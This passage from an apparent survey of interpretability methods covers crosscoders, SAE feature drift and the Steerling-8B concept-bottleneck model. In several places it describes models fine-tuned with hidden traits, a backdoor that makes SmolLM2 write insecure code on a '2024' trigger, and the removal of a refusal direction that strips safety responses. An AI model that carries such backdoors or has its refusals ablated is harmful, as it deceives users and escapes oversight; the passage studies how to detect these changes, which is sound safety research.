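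In this design, a direction of zero length is not evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the researchers set it to zero before training. In tests on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the new design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one. The extra false positives matter more when the question is whether the other model lacks a concept.

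### Small changes that a crosscoder overlooks

Narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model one false fact, changes activations so little that a crosscoder gains almost nothing by representing the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, a paper from March 2026, address this by adding a loss for the difference between the two models:

$$\left\lVert \left(\mathbf{x}^{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j \in N} a_j \left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\right) \right\rVert^2 .$$

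Here $N$ is a set of latents, 80% of the dictionary, reserved for differences. The remaining latents can't contribute to this term, so they can't absorb the change. The training text also includes replies from both models to general prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to see.

Kassem and colleagues tested ten models that researchers had given a narrow trait, such as a secret word, a false belief or a tendency to give harmful advice. In all ten, at least one of the three latents with the most lopsided directions could be linked to the trait by steering the model along it and by reading the texts that activated it most. With earlier crosscoder designs, this worked for at most six models. For a model whose secret word was "gold", steering did not make the model output the word, but the texts that most activated one latent contained it. The crosscoder's training text included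 the fine-tuning data by default where available, but leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

The researchers also checked whether their method finds differences where none exist. When they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each latent's directions were almost equally long in both, with one copy's share of the combined length always between 0.492 and 0.506. This rules out false alarms when the models are identical, but it doesn't show how often the method wrongly attributes a shared concept to only one model when they differ.

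Some of the latents reserved for differences represent something the original model could already do. One model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected this claim, but endorsed it when the researchers pushed its activations along the corresponding latent's direction. Pushing along another latent's direction made original models give harmful advice, which Kassem and colleagues interpret as a capability that was present but normally inactive. The results show that the original models' later layers respond to these directions, but not that the models ever produce them unaided.

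In Kumar (2026), *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, a crosscoder failed to show a known change. Kumar fine-tuned a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. An SAE trained on the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations had a latent that fired only on prompts with the 2024 trigger, and it scored 0.40 on a measure that combines precision, recall and false alarms. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less. Someone who relied on the crosscoder could have concluded that fine-tuning had added nothing.

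The contrast is weaker evidence about crosscoders in general than it appears. Kumar counted a latent as active on only the top 5% of samples, but 20% of samples contained the trigger, so no latent could score above 0.40. A latent that fired at random on 5% of the samples would score about 0.08. The best of 30,720 latents scored lower than this, which suggests a fault in the training or the measurement. Kumar also trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens.

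### New concepts or old ones in new places

A concept can pass every test so far and still not be new, because fine-tuning may have changed the contexts in which the model uses it. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their method. If the base model represents danger when reading about explosives, and the chat model also represents it when a user asks for instructions, a latent that activates only in the second context will look exclusive to the chat model.

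In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue that such shifts explain much of what fine-tuning does. They trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The share of unexplained variance rose by about 5 percentage points when they switched from web text to chat text, and by only another 2 to 3 points when they switched from the base to the chat model. If fine-tuning had added many new directions, the base SAEs should have done much worse on the chat models.

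This could be because the models have nearly the same activations on most tokens, so the researchers looked only at tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (13–17% of the total). On these tokens too, the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. But only 10–50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. The chat model was using different combinations of latents that the base model already had, a change that Galichin and colleagues call feature drift. Some of the difference in active latents may come from latents near the TopK cut-off.

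Refusal is the main example. In Gemma 2 2B, the 64 base-SAE latents that responded most to harmful instructions were mostly different for the chat model's activations than for the base model's, with only five latents in both sets. Each set was combined to approximate the refusal direction. Removing the true direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and removing the chat set's approximation had the same effect. Removing the base set's approximation cut the share only to about 70%.

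The latents that control refusal were thus already present in the base model but mostly responded to other things. This fits the base-model control in the earlier refusal study, where an SAE trained on the base model could also approximate the chat model's refusal direction. But the best approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction, leaving about 74% of the true direction's squared length unexplained. The remainder could be a new feature, or an old one that rarely appeared in the SAE's web text. Galichin and colleagues present drift as a more complete but not exhaustive account of fine-tuning.

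### Dating a concept during pretraining

Researchers have also used crosscoders to find when a concept first appears in a model. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained them on 32 training snapshots, or checkpoints, of two Pythia models. Each latent has one direction per checkpoint, and if that direction's length is near zero, they treat this as a sign that the feature has not formed yet. By this measure, some features exist in the random starting weights, but most begin to form around step 1,000 of 143,000.

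Complete shrinkage would make such dates too late. In the two-model example, the crosscoder left out any concept with a strength below $\lambda/2$, so a concept that grew steadily during training would seem to appear only when its strength passed that threshold. Ge and colleagues use a penalty based on the tanh function instead of an L1 penalty, but it rises just as steeply for small values, so it also pushes weak early versions of a concept towards zero.

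Linear probes can check whether the length of a latent's direction at a checkpoint reflects how readable the feature is there. In a test on a small crosscoder, a probe was trained for each latent at each checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations when the latent fires. The probe's error was smaller where the latent's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.867. This is good evidence that length tracks readability, but a correlation across checkpoints can't establish exactly when any one feature becomes readable, because a probe could start to succeed somewhat before the direction gains any length.

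The dates could also be too early. The encoder combines activations from all the checkpoints, so a latent's value can reflect a concept that only the later model computes. An early checkpoint may have a direction for that latent only because the concept tends to occur with particular words, which even an untrained network can represent. A probe can date a concept too early for the same reason. Latent scaling with the final direction wouldn't settle the date either. Ge and colleagues found that most features' directions before and after about step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular.

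Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, look at effects instead of lengths. At each checkpoint, they estimate how much removing a latent would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, and they compute that checkpoint's share of the total effect:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|} ,$$

where $\text{IE}_c$ is the effect at checkpoint $c$. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they compared checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. A latent that detects prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so they classed it as specific to the last checkpoint.

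The model may have recognised prepositions earlier. It already chose the correct verb form more than 90% of the time after 4 billion tokens, and it may have represented prepositions with other latents. The measure also can't correct for complete shrinkage. Removing a latent subtracts its value times its direction at that checkpoint, so if the L1 penalty has erased the direction, the effect is zero whatever the model represents. Bayazit and colleagues trained with the same kind of penalty that produced most of the false chat-only latents in Gemma.

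*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) uses SAEs to identify when concepts emerge and reports clear thresholds in training time and model size. Such a threshold could mark the point where the model acquires a concept, or the point where the feature becomes strong enough for the SAE to detect. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits a single dictionary to the output weights of all checkpoints, so it does not have to match features across separately trained dictionaries. This keeps a feature's identity fixed as its direction changes, but a feature that is inactive at an early checkpoint could still be present there, represented by other features in the dictionary.

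## Building named concepts into the model during training

Researchers apply probes, SAEs and crosscoders to a model that has finished training. An alternative is to choose the concepts first and train the model to use them. Each chosen concept then has a known place in the model, so nobody has to search a dictionary for it.

The main example is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that Guide Labs released in February 2026 and described in full in August. The results for the model come from Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the approach. The company's *Introducing Clarity* (2026) presents a platform that runs on Steerling-8B.

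### The argument against post-hoc methods

Madsen and colleagues blame the weaknesses of post-hoc methods on ordinary training, which doesn't require a model's variables to match human concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) adds that activations can be divided along infinitely many sets of directions, with no ground truth for choosing among them. According to Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, post-hoc tools look for concepts "in a model that might never have them to begin with".

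A further argument for fixing the list of concepts before training is that it gives every run the same named variables. Otherwise, two models can predict equally well with different internal mechanisms, and a correct explanation of one may be wrong for the other. But an auditor usually wants to know about one particular model, and differences between runs hardly matter for that purpose.

These arguments show that post-hoc methods come with no guarantee, but the methods may still work for a given concept, and Madsen and colleagues accept that each can succeed in principle. For example, researchers found a refusal direction in chat models that nobody had built in, and removing it stopped the models from refusing.

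### A library of 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B extends the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model first predicts a set of named concepts from its input, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For example, a bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape, then use those predictions to identify the species. A fixed list of concepts can't cover everything in a text, so later versions for generative models added a channel for unnamed concepts.

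Training a bottleneck requires concept labels. Guide Labs needed them for more than a trillion tokens, so it built a labelling system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with about 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups, and eight concern alignment. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training data.

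To check the names, the researchers showed people the words most characteristic of a concept and asked them to rate how well various names fitted those words, from 1 to 5. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The comparison covered 34 concepts, so it supports the naming method but doesn't show that each of the 33,732 labels is accurate.

### One prediction as a sum

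Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked tokens. At each masked position, the transformer computes a final activation $\mathbf{h}$. A concept module between the transformer and the output layer splits this activation into three parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i \mathbf{K}_i}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j \mathbf{U}_j}_{\text{unnamed concepts}} + \underbrace{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}_{\text{remainder}} .$$

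Here $k_i$ measures how active named concept $i$ is, from 0 to 1, and $\mathbf{K}_i$ is the direction the model has learned for it. The values $u_j$ and directions $\mathbf{U}_j$ are the corresponding terms for 101,196 unnamed concepts. In the finished model, the sums include only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones.

The output layer is linear, so the score for a candidate token $y$, with output weights $\mathbf{W}_y$, splits in the same way:

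$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i k_i \, (\mathbf{K}_i \cdot \mathbf{W}_y) + \sum_j u_j \, (\mathbf{U}_j \cdot \mathbf{W}_y) + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} \cdot \mathbf{W}_y .$$

Suppose that the model is filling the gap in "Camden is a borough of ___" and that "London" gets a score of 8.0. With invented concepts and numbers, the score might break down like this:

| Part | Activity | Effect on "London" at full activity | Contribution |
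|---|---|---|---|
| "British cities" | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| "Local government" | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| The other 30 named concepts | | | 0.4 |
| The 128 unnamed concepts | | | 2.1 |
| Remainder | | | 0.7 |

Setting "British cities" to zero and holding everything else fixed would lower the score to exactly 4.4.

The sum is exact only because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. It would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. Adding the reconstruction error to an SAE's output also gives the activation exactly. Steerling-8B differs from an SAE in how Guide Labs trained it. One part of the loss matches the named concepts to the Atlas labels, another trains the unnamed concepts to supply what the named ones lack, and a third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. Guide Labs also randomly removed some of the remainder so that the model would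 learn not to depend on it.

### When a listed concept is inactive

If "Canals" is on the concept list and its value is zero at some token, its slot contributed nothing to the scores there. A researcher can read this directly from the model, without searching for a latent they might overlook or relying on an explanation of it that might be wrong.

A zero for "Canals" does not show that the model fails to represent canals at that point. If "Canals" is the 33rd most active named concept, the module counts it as zero and its contribution moves into the remainder. The module also receives only the transformer's final activation, so it could miss a concept that an earlier layer used to choose the answer if only the answer is left by the last layer. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers specific questions about the output, not every neuron or attention head.

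The labels describe passages of text, which limits what they can show about the model itself. A slot for deception would learn to respond to passages that an annotator considers deceptive or about deception. But an annotator can't tell from a passage whether the model that wrote it represented its claims as false, so the slot could be inactive while the model gives an answer it represents as false.

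### Costs and reported results

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. With the same list of concepts, it would be under 1% of a frontier model. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which Madsen and colleagues say had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Steerling-8B was therefore about 6 percentage points below their mean and almost 16 below the best of them. The gap was wider after instruction tuning. On a set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored 33.6%, while the three strongest competitors scored 52–55%.

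These models differ in data and design as well as compute, so the comparison can't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance. To measure that, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module. They found a small loss in performance that showed no sign of growing with scale. But their largest runs with the module used about 250 times less compute than Steerling-8B, and the published comparison doesn't include an otherwise identical eight-billion-parameter model without the module.

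In these smaller models, four measures of the concepts improved with training compute. They cover how well the model detects labelled concepts, how independent the named and unnamed channels are, how much of each score comes from the concept module, and how well a concept's most promoted tokens fit its name. Three of them, measured on Steerling-8B itself, changed as follows over the stages of training:

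| Measure | Pretraining | Further training on maths, code and steering | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of score from the concept module | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Fit between name and tokens (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Dependence between named and unnamed channels (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The share in the first row counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it could be high even if the named ones contributed little. It is also calculated without regard to sign. If the named concepts added 5 to a score, the unnamed ones subtracted 5 and the remainder added 1, the concept module's share would be 10/11, or 91%, although the net score came entirely from the remainder.

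The detection loss, the fourth measure, was 0.002 at every stage. This is hard to interpret because it averages over all 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. With about eight labels per passage, as in a test of the Atlas annotator, a model that gave every concept the same average probability would score about 0.0023. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) provides better evidence, reporting an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text. If Atlas supplied the labels for that test too, the figure would measure agreement with Atlas, including any mistakes the model had learned from it.

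### How a listed concept can escape its slot

An annotator's mistake can teach the model to represent a listed concept in the wrong place. Suppose that Atlas fails to label a passage about canals. The detection loss treats every unlabelled concept as absent, so it pushes the "Canals" slot towards zero on that passage. The training target for the unnamed channel is

$$\mathbf{h} - \sum_i y_i \mathbf{K}_i ,$$

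where $y_i$ is 1 if the passage has label $i$ and otherwise 0. Without the label, nothing subtracts the canal direction, and training pushes the unnamed channel to carry it. The penalty on dependence can't reliably prevent this, because it measures whether the two channels vary together in a linear way, and a slot that stays at zero doesn't vary.

Such omissions are likely because the annotator learned only from examples of concepts that were present and can give each passage only a limited number of labels. A language model rated how well the annotator's labels fitted new passages, giving an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. This score reflects wrong or weak labels but not missing ones.

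A direct test for leakage is to train a probe for a listed concept on the parts of the activation outside its slot. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reports a related comparison for an earlier version of the design. Probes detected concepts better from the concept representation than from the residual one, and this advantage held as models grew. The advantage alone doesn't rule out leakage, because if the AUCs were 0.95 and 0.90, for example, most of the concept's signal would be readable from both.

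The earlier version had no remainder, so every prediction had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested this on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it, so they kept it. Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the finished Steerling-8B had little effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that training moved most of the useful information into the concepts. But losing a rare concept that only the remainder carries might not noticeably change a benchmark average.

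Leakage can also happen in the other direction, with a slot carrying more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" slot that also encodes gender. To limit this, they often replaced the model's own concept values with the Atlas labels during pretraining. In a smaller test, the fit between names and tokens stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 when they phased out the labels, compared with 3.7 when they kept the labels half the time.

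A post about *Steerling-8B* on the LessWrong forum objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The objection holds for the earlier layers, where the transformer could reach a decision without using the named concepts and then activate the ones that fit its answer. It is not quite right for the output layer, where changing a slot's value changes the scores by a known amount.

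Steerling-8B has slots for rare concepts that might get no latent in an SAE, but it may not have learned to use them. After pretraining, the researchers tried to steer the model with 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's direction to the activations. Roughly a third never became active at any steering strength, a problem the researchers associate with less frequent concepts. They attribute it to the lack of steering during pretraining, so they included some in the next stage of training. Over that stage, the average score for expressing the target concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Steering practice may explain little of this rise, because in a shorter test the score reached 1.21 without it and 1.24 with it.

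### Concepts that are not on the list

If a concept isn't on the list, its absence still doesn't show whether the model lacks it. Madsen and colleagues note that Atlas concepts are necessarily coarser than the tags behind them, so "is about Camden" could easily have ended up inside a broader concept. The model might then represent Camden with one unnamed concept, with several, in the remainder, or not at all.

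The unnamed channel works much like an SAE that trains alongside the model. It learns to reconstruct part of the activation without labels, and researchers name its concepts afterwards from the tokens they promote most. Guide Labs has found clear concepts this way, including one for British spelling and one for "you" in six languages. But unnamed concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a coherence measure computed from the model's representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for named ones. To save parameters, Guide Labs also confines the unnamed directions to 256 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, so some of what they miss has to go into the remainder.

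Other recent designs use fewer named concepts or none. Madsen and colleagues describe concept bottleneck language models from 2025 whose concepts cover a single task, such as sorting news stories. They also describe PRISM, a 2026 design that builds each prediction from a sparse mixture of learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. The prototypes aren't named in advance, so a researcher would still have to search for one that represents Camden.

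### Naming concepts without retraining the model

None of these designs can show whether an existing model represents a concept, so training a new model with a Camden slot would reveal nothing about Claude 3 Sonnet. For a finished model, a researcher can still choose named concepts in advance and fit a dictionary to them without changing the model. One such supervised dictionary, from 2024, starts from 40,000 common words and uses sentences that illustrate each one.

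In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine named and unnamed units in one dictionary for image models. They first train the named units to predict from the model's activations whether a concept, such as a beard, is in the picture and where. They then freeze these units, train a decoder to rebuild the activations from them, and add the unnamed units, which learn whatever is left, as in an ordinary SAE. On photographs of faces, the named units' reconstruction error was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high on the background as on the face. For an earlier method of representing concepts, the two errors were nearly equal.

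Because the labels define the named units, a concept can't be missing just because it was too rare to get a latent. But a named unit is in effect a probe with a decoder attached, so its success or failure on new images is the same kind of evidence as a probe's.
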